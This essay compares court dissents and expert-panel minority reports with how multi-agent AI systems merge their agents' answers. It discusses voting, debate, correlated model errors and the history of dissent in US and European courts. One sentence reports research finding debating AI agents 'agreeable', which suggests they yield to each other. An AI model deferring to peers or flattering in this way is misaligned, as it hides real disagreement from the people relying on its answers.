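# Dissenting opinions and minority reports in courts and expert panels as templates for AI outputs

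## What a recorded dissent is, and what a single verdict leaves out

A dissent is a recorded statement by a member of a deciding or advising group who rejects the group's conclusion. Judges on many high courts publish dissents alongside the court's judgment. Scientific panels, regulators and intelligence agencies have related practices, including the minority report, a reasoned account of a position that fewer than half of the group hold, delivered with the majority's conclusion. The problem of how to report disagreement now comes up in AI too, because many systems put one question to several running instances of a language model, known as agents, and give the user a single answer.

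Suppose an insurer has five agents assess whether it should pay a claim for water damage under a policy that covers a burst pipe but excludes a slow leak. Three agents answer yes and two answer no. Another model, the synthesizer, combines the five answers into a text for the claims manager. It writes, "Yes. The claim meets the conditions of the policy." The manager cannot tell from this whether the agents split 3–2 or all agreed. The manager also doesn't learn that both outvoted agents cited a line in the plumber's report about corrosion several months old, which would take a minute to check.

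### Forms of recorded disagreement

The smallest improvement would be to add the vote count, as in "Yes, 3–2." The manager would then know that members disagreed, but not what they disagreed about. Committees often prefer a phrase like "some members felt that the cause was unclear", which gives the topic of the disagreement but not the number of dissenters. One member may have quibbled over wording, or two may have rejected the conclusion. Such phrases are typical of a consensus statement, a single text that a group issues in the name of all its members, whether or not each of them agrees with all of it.

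A concurrence is a separate opinion that accepts the outcome but gives different reasons for it. For example, one of the three agents that answered yes might have concluded that the leak was slow, but that the insurer must pay anyway because an earlier letter waived the exclusion. That agent agrees with the two dissenters on the main question of fact. Three of the five agents then think the pipe leaked slowly, but a manager who saw only "3–2" would guess the opposite.

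A signed dissent with reasons identifies the dissenting member, the conclusion they reject and the evidence for their view. A judge who signs a dissent stakes their reputation on the argument. An agent has no reputation to lose in that sense, but a signature could still identify the model, its instructions and the documents it had. The manager would need those details to judge whether two dissenting agents reached their views independently.

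More detail can make a report less useful, because reasons take time to read and a fluent dissent can lead a reader to reject a correct majority view. The weight the two agents deserve depends on how the group reached its votes and how often its members make the same mistakes.

### How a group of agents arrives at one answer

The simplest procedure is majority voting. A program sends the same question to each agent separately, extracts an answer from each reply and returns the most frequent one. Multi-agent debate adds an exchange between the agents. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the version on which much later work builds:

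1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, or stops early if all the answers match.
4. If the answers still differ, the program takes a vote.

In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 gems, and the other gave the correct total of 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the second agent's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The exchange corrected the first agent's error, but a reader who sees only the last round finds two agents in agreement and no sign that their first answers differed by 370 gems.

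Three agents debating for two rounds solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for majority voting and 67.0% for a single agent. Du and colleagues also remarked that their agents were "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Voting did better than debate in a later paper, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72.1%, the best variant of debate 73.8%, and a vote without any exchange between agents 76.9%. The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which agents change their answers during debate, but their expected probability of being right stays the same from one round to the next.

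Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reach a related result. In their model, groups of similar agents tend to settle on whatever most of them thought at the start, even when that is a misconception they picked up from shared training data.

So the vote after the last round is a poor record of how far the agents disagreed. Any dissent written at that point comes only from agents that did not give way. The protocol in He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, preserves more of the history. Three agents from different vendors first answer alone. Each then goes through two rounds of debate, stating every time whether it has changed its answer and why, and only then do they vote. (When these votes split 2–1, the outvoted agent was right about a quarter of the time.)

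The rule for ending the discussion matters too. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus*, compared seven rules. In four, the agents vote by choosing one answer, ranking all the answers, approving as many as they like, or dividing up to 25 points among them. In the other three, they talk until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agree. A discussion that ends in unanimity leaves no dissent to record, even if the agents disagreed at first. With approval voting, the agents often approved every answer, and 59% of those debates ended without a decision.

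"Debate" has a second meaning in AI research that is easy to confuse with the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who picks one. The researchers assign the positions, and neither model is supposed to give way. The losing argument is therefore an assigned dissent, an objection that the researchers told the model to make. It may well contain a good point, but it isn't evidence that the question is contested, because the procedure supplies an opponent every time.

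### When a majority is good evidence

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies when each member of a group has the same probability, greater than one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

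If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. In general, if each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With five voters at 70%, the figure is about 0.837. The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when voters are usually wrong. On questions where each voter is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

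Independence is the weak assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not make their votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems* that voters who never meet may still have heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method, and such common causes push their votes in the same direction. Members then tend to make mistakes together, which are called correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

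Language models' answers have many common causes, starting with the text used to train the models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies, so using better models does not solve the problem of shared errors.

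A majority vote improves a panel's accuracy less when its members tend to make the same errors. For three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority's accuracy is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ if they are independent and falls to *p* if they are identical (Zhang, 2026, *Unanimously Bullish*). For larger panels, a standard formula treats *k* correlated voters as equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority matched the most common human answer in 72.0% of cases, whereas independent voters with the same individual error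 rates would have matched it in about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

A panel made of repeated samples from one model is worse still. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models and found that samples of the same model erred almost identically. Across different model families, the correlation was about 0.6, on a scale that measures the tendency behind the votes and so runs higher than Kohli's. By their formula, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters.

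The same arithmetic shows what the insurer's manager loses when the synthesizer leaves out the count. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each of the five agents is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The first column of figures below assumes independent errors. The second extends Zhang's model of correlated voters to five agents, with a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured.

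| Vote for "yes" | Chance that "yes" is right, independent errors | Chance that "yes" is right, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 85% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 67% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 55% |

If the agents' errors are independent, a 3–2 vote is exactly as strong as one agent's vote, because two of the yes votes cancel the two noes. If their errors are correlated, it is weaker evidence, since a split suggests that these agents do badly on this kind of case. The synthesizer gives the same "yes" at any probability from 55% to 85%, but a manager who would pay at 85% might want to read the plumber's report at 55%. The exact figures depend on the model, and a real insurer would have to measure its own agents.

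### Majorities that contradict each other

A count would repair that loss. It would not repair another one, which arises when a conclusion rests on several separate questions. The standard illustration comes from contract law. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. Three judges hear the case:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
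|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when every judge on a court reasons correctly, a majority can find that a contract was valid, a majority can find that it was breached, and a majority can still reject the liability that follows from those two findings. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. In such a case, the court will hold the defendant liable if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion.

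The verdict, "not liable, 2–1", leaves out most of this. The two judges in the majority disagree on both questions and agree only on the result. Judge A, the dissenter, is the only one who agrees with most of the court on both. The separate opinions show a business that uses the same form of contract that two of the three judges consider it valid, so it should expect to win a later case with an obvious breach. They also show the losing side that the result would change on appeal if B is wrong about the breach or C is wrong about the contract. The legal scholar Bruce Chapman notes that lawyers are used to judges who back one outcome for different reasons. There has been less discussion of cases where the majority's view on each question contradicts the majority's verdict.

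In the Tidewater case of 1949, the US Supreme Court upheld a statute although a majority of the justices rejected each of the two grounds offered for it. Cohen, in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, discusses *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* and *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* as further examples.

List and Pettit give a sharper example, in which three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each point has a 2–1 majority in its favour. A synthesizer that listed the points most agents accept, then drew the conclusion that follows from them, would recommend something every agent had rejected.

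List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, weigh all members equally, treat all propositions by the same rule, and still guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that when the two methods conflict, judges should openly discuss which one suits the case and take a "metavote" on it. A synthesizer normally makes that choice without telling anyone, and a reader can discover it only if the record includes the agents' answers to the separate questions.

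### Five questions for every case

Courts, panels and agencies have settled these matters very differently. We can compare their practices with one another, and with what AI systems do, by asking five questions.

1. Who writes the dissent? Dissenters can put their own best argument. A chair or a synthesizer who sides with the majority may soften it, even without meaning to.
2. Is it signed and published? A name lets readers judge the source and count how many separate sources there are. Publication lets outsiders check later who was right, but it may also discourage members from dissenting at all.
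3. Does it give reasons? The corrosion in the plumber's report is useful to the claims manager because the manager can go and look at it.
4. Does it reach the summary that the decision-maker reads? A careful dissent in an appendix does little for a manager who reads one paragraph.
5. Must the decision-maker answer it? Some institutions impose a duty to answer, a rule that the decision-maker must reply to a dissent, usually in writing, before or when deciding. Under such a rule the manager could still pay the claim, but would first have to write down why the corrosion does not matter.

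## Signed dissents in the United States Supreme Court

Any of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can write a dissent of any length, sign it and have it published in the same document as the Court's judgment. The justice who writes the majority opinion often responds to the dissent but has no duty to. This arrangement took more than a century to become routine.

### From many opinions to one

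American judges inherited the English practice of giving separate opinions. In the Court of King's Bench, the judges gave their opinions aloud in turn, so lawyers had to count the votes to learn who had won, then compare the winning side's speeches to work out which reasoning would bind later courts. Lord Mansfield, who became Lord Chief Justice in 1756, had the judges confer in private and issue a single anonymous "opinion of the court" instead. As Bumatay (2024) recounts in *The Value of Dissent*, Americans argued over the two methods in the first decades of the republic. Thomas Jefferson favoured separate opinions, partly because they showed that each judge had studied the case and partly because he feared a powerful federal judiciary.

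When John Marshall was chief justice, from 1801 to 1835, one justice, usually Marshall, delivered a signed opinion for the Court. About 93% of its more than a thousand decisions were unanimous. Admirers credit Marshall's charm and intellect, but the justices also shared a Washington boardinghouse for two months of the year, and the law required them to hear many routine property and contract disputes. Justice William Johnson, who wrote about half of the Marshall Court's dissents, gave a less flattering explanation in an 1822 letter to Jefferson. He called one colleague incompetent and another slow, and said that people commonly counted two of the others as one judge. The Court still follows the compromise that emerged: it issues one opinion, and any justice may add a concurrence or a dissent.

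For a long time the justices rarely used that freedom. The last figure below comes from the vote counts in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*, and the others come from Bumatay's history.

| Period | Decisions with a dissent |
|---|---|
| 1801–1835, under Marshall | about 7% |
| 1836–1864, under Roger Taney | about 15% |
| 1801–1940 as a whole | 7% |
| 1941–1997 | 52% |
| Term that began in October 2025 | 56% (32 of 57 argued cases) |

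The docket partly explains the jump. Congress gave the Court control over its own caseload in 1925, and as Donald (2019) notes in *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*, the cases that now reach it tend to be hard. But the jump came more than a decade after that law, which suggests that the justices' habits changed as well. Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that early justices tended to hold back their dissents when public support for the Court was low or other branches of government threatened it. That restraint collapsed after the 1930s. The early Court's near-unanimity was therefore partly a policy and is poor evidence of how often the justices agreed.

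Even justices who dissented often gave no reasons. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered mentally defective. The only recorded disagreement is the line "Mr. Justice Butler dissents" at the end. Scholars still speculate about why Pierce Butler objected.

In the 57 argued cases of the latest term, the justices wrote 42 dissents and 52 concurrences. Twenty-three of the decisions (40%) were unanimous, compared with 42%, 44% and 50% in the three terms before, according to SCOTUSblog. In seven of the 23, the justices agreed only on the outcome.

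Signed dissents show which justices disagreed as well as how many. Sixteen cases ended 6–3, and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor were the three dissenters in 13 of them. Sotomayor sided with Kagan in 94% of the term's cases and with Jackson equally often, whereas Jackson and Clarence Thomas agreed in only 52%. When three justices nearly always vote together, the third signature adds little information to the first two, much as a second copy of one language model adds little to a panel. A dissent signed by both Jackson and Thomas would be more surprising, and a reader might want to look at it more closely.

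These statistics leave out a large part of the Court's work. Vladeck (2026), in *Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in the same term, more than twice the number of argued decisions. In some of them, including an order about deporting people to countries other than their own, the majority gave no explanation, so a dissenting justice had no reasoning to answer.

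### From the first vote to the published text

After hearing argument, the justices meet in private. The chief justice speaks and votes first, followed by the others in order of seniority. If the chief justice is in the majority, the chief chooses who will write for the Court. Otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. Adam Feldman, who compiles statistics on the Court, told The Washington Times (2026) that the chief's power to assign opinions gives Chief Justice John Roberts an incentive to stay near the centre that no other justice has.

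The justice chosen to write the majority opinion sends a draft to the other eight. Each can join it, ask for changes as a condition of joining, or write a separate opinion. A dissenter circulates a draft too. The majority's author may then revise the Court's opinion to address the criticism, and the dissenter may revise the dissent in response. Justices can change their votes until the Court announces its decision.

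Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a justice from 1993 to 2020, wrote the 1996 opinion holding that the Virginia Military Institute could not refuse to admit women. In a lecture, *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, Ginsburg (2007) recalled that the published opinion was much better than her first draft because Antonin Scalia's dissent had forced her to improve it. Her article of the same title (2010) makes the general point that an impressive dissent leads the justice writing for the majority to refine and clarify the draft. Once, a dissent she had written for herself and one colleague won over enough other justices to become the opinion of the Court, with only two justices left on the other side.

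Some draft dissents are never issued. Louis Brandeis, a justice from 1916 to 1939, would withdraw a dissent if the majority softened its opinion. He sometimes withdrew one even when the majority changed nothing, because he expected the decision to do little harm. His unpublished opinions have been collected in a book.

Justices fairly often switch sides between the private vote and publication. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites a study of the 1969–1985 terms by Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, which found that at least one justice did so in 36.6% of cases, usually to join the majority. Byron White, for example, switched to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, and switched the other way in only 3.3%. The published vote thus understates the initial disagreement, as does the last round of a debate between AI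 agents. It also doesn't show why a justice switched. The majority's argument may have persuaded White, or he may have given up a dissent in return for a change to the opinion.

Ginsburg was judging her own work when she called the final opinion better. Epstein and colleagues used a cruder measure, the length of the majority opinion. They studied 335 signed decisions in argued cases from three terms, adjusting for the importance and subject of the cases. A single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words in the majority opinion if the majority mentioned the dissent. If it did not, the difference was 277 words, too small to distinguish from chance. Longer opinions aren't necessarily better, but the pattern fits her account because the extra text appears when the majority's author engages with the dissenter.

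Corley and Ward (2020), in *Intracourt Dialogue*, found that majority opinions more often cite and discuss dissents that rest on formal, logical argument, cite many of the Court's precedents and bring together justices from different ideological camps. These seem like good reasons to take a dissent seriously. A negative emotional tone also made a reply from the majority more likely, which gives dissenters who want an answer some reason to write angrily.

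### Tidewater: a result without an agreed reason

Separate opinions are especially useful when the majority is divided. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), an insurance company from Washington, D.C., sued a Virginia company in federal court in Maryland. The Constitution allows federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states, but Marshall had ruled in 1805 that the District of Columbia did not count as a state for this purpose. In 1940 Congress passed a law that opened the federal courts to the District's citizens anyway, and the justices had to decide whether that law was constitutional.

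The Court could uphold the law by finding that Congress's power to govern the District under Article I of the Constitution was enough by itself, or by departing from Marshall's ruling and treating the District as a state.

| Justices | Is the Article I power enough? | Is the District a "state"? | Can the court hear the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | yes | no | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | no | yes | yes |
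| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (6–3) | no (7–2) | yes (5–4) |

The Court upheld the law, and Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that minorities who disagreed with each other had combined to produce a result that majorities opposed. This is another example of the discursive dilemma, except that either ground was enough to uphold the law, while the contract case required both conditions to be met.

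The insurer could now sue, but lower courts had a harder time knowing what else followed from the decision. Six justices had denied that Congress could use its Article I powers in this way, but four of the six were dissenters, whose opinions are not binding. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court later directed judges in such cases to follow the narrowest grounds that support the result. That does not help much with *Tidewater*, because neither of its two grounds is a narrower version of the other. A synthesizer that had to write a single reasoned answer for the nine justices would need to choose one of these grounds, and at least six justices would reject whichever it chose.

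### Later courts, legislatures and the public

Charles Evans Hughes, chief justice in the 1930s, called a dissent an appeal to "the intelligence of a future day", when a later court may correct the error. The clearest use of a dissent is to preserve an argument for that court, but it can also help people who can act sooner.

Ginsburg addressed one of her best-known dissents to Congress. Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a Goodyear tyre plant, discovered that she was paid 15–40% less than men doing the same job. A jury found that Goodyear had probably paid her less because she was a woman. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her because she had not complained within 180 days of each pay decision. Ginsburg objected that an employee often cannot know what her colleagues earn until much later, and wrote that it was now up to Congress to correct the Court's reading of the statute. The House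 of Representatives passed a bill to do that within about two months, and the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act became law in 2009. Ginsburg's dissent showed legislators which rule to change and why, though Congress might have acted without it.

Dissenters have addressed the public directly as well. When the Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could never be citizens, Benjamin Curtis sent his dissent to the Boston newspapers so they could print it on the day of the decision. Justices today have a milder way to draw attention to a dissent. When the Court announces a decision in the courtroom, the majority's author normally summarises only the majority opinion and briefly mentions any dissent, but a dissenter who thinks the majority's error is serious enough can read out a summary too. Justices did this seven times in the 2006–07 term, then a record, and six of those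 cases had split 5–4.

On the federal appeals courts, where three judges usually hear a case, a dissent can also draw the Supreme Court's attention. Epstein and colleagues found that, among petitions for review from 1986 to 1993, the Court accepted 1.7% when the appeals court had been unanimous and 9.0% when a judge had dissented. Some of that gap must come from the cases themselves, since a difficult legal question both divides judges and interests the Supreme Court. But the justices receive far more petitions than they can study closely, and a dissent is an easy way to spot those that may deserve a second look.

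### What dissenting costs and how often it works

Epstein and colleagues start from the assumption that judges dislike dissenting. Writing a dissent takes time, and it annoys colleagues, who then have to revise their own opinion. So a judge who disagrees will keep quiet unless the expected gain in influence, reputation or self-expression is worth the trouble. They call this reluctance "dissent aversion". (Posner was an appeals judge himself.)

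Their main evidence is the contrast between two levels of court. At least one justice dissented in 62% of Supreme Court cases between 1952 and 2008, compared with just under 8% of published appeals court decisions in a sample from 1989–1991. One obvious explanation is that nine people are less likely to agree than three. To see how much this matters, suppose that each judge independently favours the party bringing the appeal with probability *p*, and that when the judges are divided, a dissent appears with probability *d*. The chance of a dissent on a panel of *n* judges is then

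*d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where the part in brackets is the chance that the judges do not all vote the same way. If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 1, there is a dissent in 63% of cases with three judges and 96% with nine. Panel size alone would make dissent about one and a half times as common, but the real ratio is about eight. Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to stronger dissent aversion on the appeals courts, where each judge writes about 54 majority opinions a year and a justice only eight to ten. The Supreme Court's harder cases presumably account for some of it too. Within the appeals courts, a caseload 10% heavier went with a dissent rate about 7% lower.

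They also give an example of how much disagreement can go unrecorded. Suppose an appeals court that sits in panels of three has five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones. Judges from different parties disagree in 40% of cases, and a judge outnumbered by the other party dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements. A dissent will then appear in about 8% of all cases, close to the rate in their sample. If the same judges dissented whenever they disagreed, the figure would be about 32%. The 40% and the quarter are assumptions, but the example shows why a unanimous ruling from a busy court is weak evidence that all three judges were convinced.

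Most dissents have little visible effect on the law. Epstein and colleagues traced citations to 206 Supreme Court cases with exactly one dissenting opinion. The Court later cited the majority opinions an average of 7.8 times each and the dissents 0.24 times. It never cited 175 of the dissents. Of 80 appeals court dissents, 72 were never cited by their own court.

A dissent's quality seems to matter, since Smelcer found that later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that were clearly written and well grounded in legal authority. But citations don't measure the influence a dissent has before publication, when it changes the majority's draft or persuades a colleague. A dissent that persuades enough colleagues, as Ginsburg's once did, becomes the majority opinion, so the dissents left for scholars to study are those that failed to persuade a majority.

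### Famous dissents and forgotten ones

Defenders of dissent often cite cases in which the Court later came around to the dissenter's view. John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld a law requiring separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. He predicted that the decision would come to seem pernicious. The Court rejected segregation in public schools 58 years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the Court upheld long prison sentences for Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Brandeis, argued that the government could punish such speech only when it threatened immediate harm. The Court adopted a similar rule in 1969.

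Both stories are true, but people tell them because the dissenters eventually won, so they provide very little evidence of how often dissenters turn out to be right. Measuring that would require taking every dissent from a given year and tracking what happened to each one.

The citation figures allow a rough estimate of how many dissents later became law. If every dissent the Court later cited had become law, the share would be 31 of 206, or 15%. The true share is probably much lower, because a justice may cite a dissent in passing or in another dissent. But the count can miss dissents that succeeded, because the Court can adopt a dissenter's position without citing the dissent, and Congress can write it into a statute. It also followed the oldest cases, from the 1963 term, for less than fifty years, which is too short to capture a wait as long as Harlan's. Even with these allowances, Harlan's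 dissent in *Plessy* is far from typical.

Later courts did not adopt every dissent that Justice Harlan supported. In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), he joined the dissent when the Court decided 6–2 that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was an American citizen.

People who build AI panels can estimate the reliability of dissents better than legal historians can, because they can run the panel on questions with known answers and count how often the outvoted agent was right, as He and colleagues did. That figure helps readers judge the next minority report more than stories about Harlan do.

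### The case against publishing dissents

Learned Hand, an influential appeals judge, thought dissent could be "disastrous" because a court's authority depends largely on appearing united, an idea researchers have since tested on members of the public. Ginsburg partly agreed. She thought *Brown* carried extra weight because all nine justices signed one opinion at a time when Southern officials were looking for any excuse to resist the ruling. A dissent can also make the law less certain. The dissenter may exaggerate a ruling's reach to emphasise the harm it will do, and lawyers in later cases can then quote the exaggeration.

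The effect on relations between judges is less clear. Curtis resigned within months of *Dred Scott*, after a bitter quarrel with Chief Justice Taney. Yet Scalia counted William Brennan among his best friends on the Court, though they disagreed constantly, and Ginsburg said much the same of Scalia. Epstein and colleagues note that the justices have got on well in some periods and badly in others, with no apparent link to how often they dissented. They suspect that the strain is worse on the busier appeals courts, where the majority has less time to answer a dissent.

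Dissenters also have more freedom to write for effect. A justice writing for the majority has to keep at least four colleagues on board, which tends to make the prose blander. *The Brooding Spirit of the Law* quotes Benjamin Cardozo, who described the Court's spokesman as cautious and "fearful of the vivid word", while the dissenter "speaks to the future". The press rewards vividness too. After the latest term, the legal news service Law360 published *The Sharpest Dissents From The Supreme Court Term*. A striking dissent may therefore get more attention than its argument deserves.

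Brandeis rationed his dissents because he held that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. Ginsburg tried to follow him by saving her dissents for important questions. She thought a justice could leave the Court's reading of an ambiguous tax clause unchallenged, since Congress can amend the clause. Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* argues against this restraint. If justices suppress their objections in minor cases, some of the unanimous decisions that the Court's defenders cite are not really unanimous. The practice also requires justices to know in advance which cases are minor, but a small exception to a legal rule can grow over the years until it threatens the rule.

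## Courts that keep the vote secret, and courts that stopped doing so

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no dissents, concurrences or vote counts. It has one judge from each of the EU's 27 member states, and panels of three or five judges hear most cases. The Court's statute requires the judges to keep their deliberations secret. Each judgment is a single text that names the panel's members but doesn't show which of them agreed with it, so readers can't tell a 3–2 ruling from a 5–0 one.

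The founders modelled the Court on France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, whose judges have never been allowed to publish dissents. They also borrowed the idea of the advocate general, a non-voting member of the Court who in many cases publishes a signed opinion before the judges deliberate. If the judges then rule differently, readers can compare the two lines of reasoning but cannot tell whether any judge agreed with the advocate general.

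### Settling disagreement by wording

Judges who cannot publish their objections have to argue for including them in the judgment itself. In *Judicial Protection in the European Union*, Henry Schermers and Denis Waelbroeck (2001) contrast the Court of Justice in Luxembourg with courts that allow dissents. On a court that allows them, once a majority and a minority have formed, the president can tell the minority to write a dissent and then adopt the majority's view. In Luxembourg the minority doesn't have that option, and judges who work closely together are reluctant simply to outvote their colleagues. They keep talking until they find a position the minority can accept, so some of its arguments end up in the judgment.

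Secrecy makes judgments less clear. Judges can leave out a point they cannot agree on, or choose a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Suppose five judges agree that a national rule on food labels breaks EU law. Three think it discriminates against foreign producers, and two think it is stricter than it needs to be. They might write only that the rule "is not justified in the circumstances". A national court later ruling on an equally strict law that treats all producers alike would not know whether that law also breaks EU law. According to Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU*, many critics blame secrecy for poor reasoning in the Court's judgments.

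A synthesizer told to write something all five of the insurer's agents could accept might do the same, with a line such as "the claim appears broadly consistent with the policy".

Lech Garlicki, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes dissents, describes the opposite effect. His *Note on Dissent in the European Court of Human Rights* calls separate opinions a "safety valve". Because dissenters can state their own view, the majority doesn't have to fill its text with compromises. Readers get a clearer judgment and a better idea of how much support it had, but the minority may have less influence on its content.

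### The case for secrecy

Schermers and Waelbroeck give further reasons for keeping votes secret. EU law was new and had many gaps, and they thought that firm rulings would establish its authority better than rulings that might be reversed when one judge left. Secrecy also helps keep rulings consistent, because a judge who has publicly dissented may feel obliged to repeat the objection in later cases, while one whose disagreement stayed private can more easily accept the earlier ruling and build on it.

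The third reason is to protect judges' careers, since their governments can decline to renominate them when their six-year terms end. Schermers and Waelbroeck worry less about governments than about the public at home, which may expect its "own" judge to defend the national interest. They see similar problems with halfway measures such as publishing the vote without names. A count of 5–0 would reveal how every judge on the panel had voted.

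Other scholars find this unconvincing. *Comment on Katalin Kelemen* favours lifting the ban on dissents, dismisses the danger of government influence and suggests that many judges simply prefer to work behind a "smoke screen". Perju (2009) argues in *Reason and Authority in the ECJ* that separate opinions would let the Court "renegotiate" its relationship with the European public.

### The judicial trilemma

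The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack turned the argument about careers into a general claim about international courts, which they call the "judicial trilemma". They consider three goals:

- Independence: judges can decide cases without fear of punishment or hope of reward.
- Accountability: governments keep some control over judges, mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them.
- Transparency: outsiders can see how each judge voted.

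Dunoff and Pollack argue that a court can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. If a government can see how a judge voted and can also refuse to reappoint that judge, it can punish the vote, which makes the judge less independent. A court can avoid this by keeping votes secret, as the EU court in Luxembourg does, or by giving judges non-renewable terms, which makes them less accountable.

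The Strasbourg court is a useful test because it has long published separate opinions but has changed its rules on reappointment. Its judgments give the vote count on each point but not how each judge voted. Garlicki notes, however, that judges who vote against a judgment nearly always write a dissent, so a government can usually work out how its judge voted. Until 2010 the judges served six-year terms and could stand for re-election. If the trilemma holds, this put their independence at risk.

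The evidence from that period is mixed. The prospect of re-election did not stop judges from writing separately. From 2005 to 2007, 38 of the 56 judgments by the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 that hears the most important cases, came with at least one separate opinion. Garlicki wrote in 2008 that the "patriotic" judges, who had felt obliged to dissent almost every time, had disappeared. If so, the problem faded while judges still needed re-election, which the trilemma does not explain. But Garlicki was describing his own colleagues, and the member states still saw a risk. In 2010 they introduced a single nine-year term to strengthen the judges' independence.

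Formal rules only partly determine how independent judges are. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarises one contributor's examples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to protect judges could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure them, whereas courts in Costa Rica and Argentina kept some independence despite strong accountability. Issuing judgments collectively does not always protect judges either. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body because it objected to rulings that Chang and his colleagues had issued jointly.

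### How Norway and Germany came to publish dissents

Norway's Supreme Court started publishing its justices' individual opinions in 1863, after resisting the idea for more than four decades, largely out of concern for its reputation. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the court's decisions now include a dissent. The share peaked at 29% in 1999, four years after a reform gave the court almost complete freedom to choose its criminal cases.

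Germany waited another century to allow published dissents. Dieter Grimm, in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe*, traces the opposition to them back to absolute monarchy, when judges ruled in the monarch's name, and to the legal codes that European states adopted from the late eighteenth century. Lawyers believed that a code held one correct answer to every legal question, so they saw a dissent as an error that courts had no reason to publish.

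The German parliament made an exception to the secrecy of judges' votes in 1970, when it allowed judges of the Federal Constitutional Court to publish dissents, almost twenty years after the court opened. Grimm explains that constitutional courts have a political function that ordinary courts lack, because they can review the acts of parliaments and governments. The same reform limited the judges to a single twelve-year term, so nobody could refuse to reappoint them because of a dissent.

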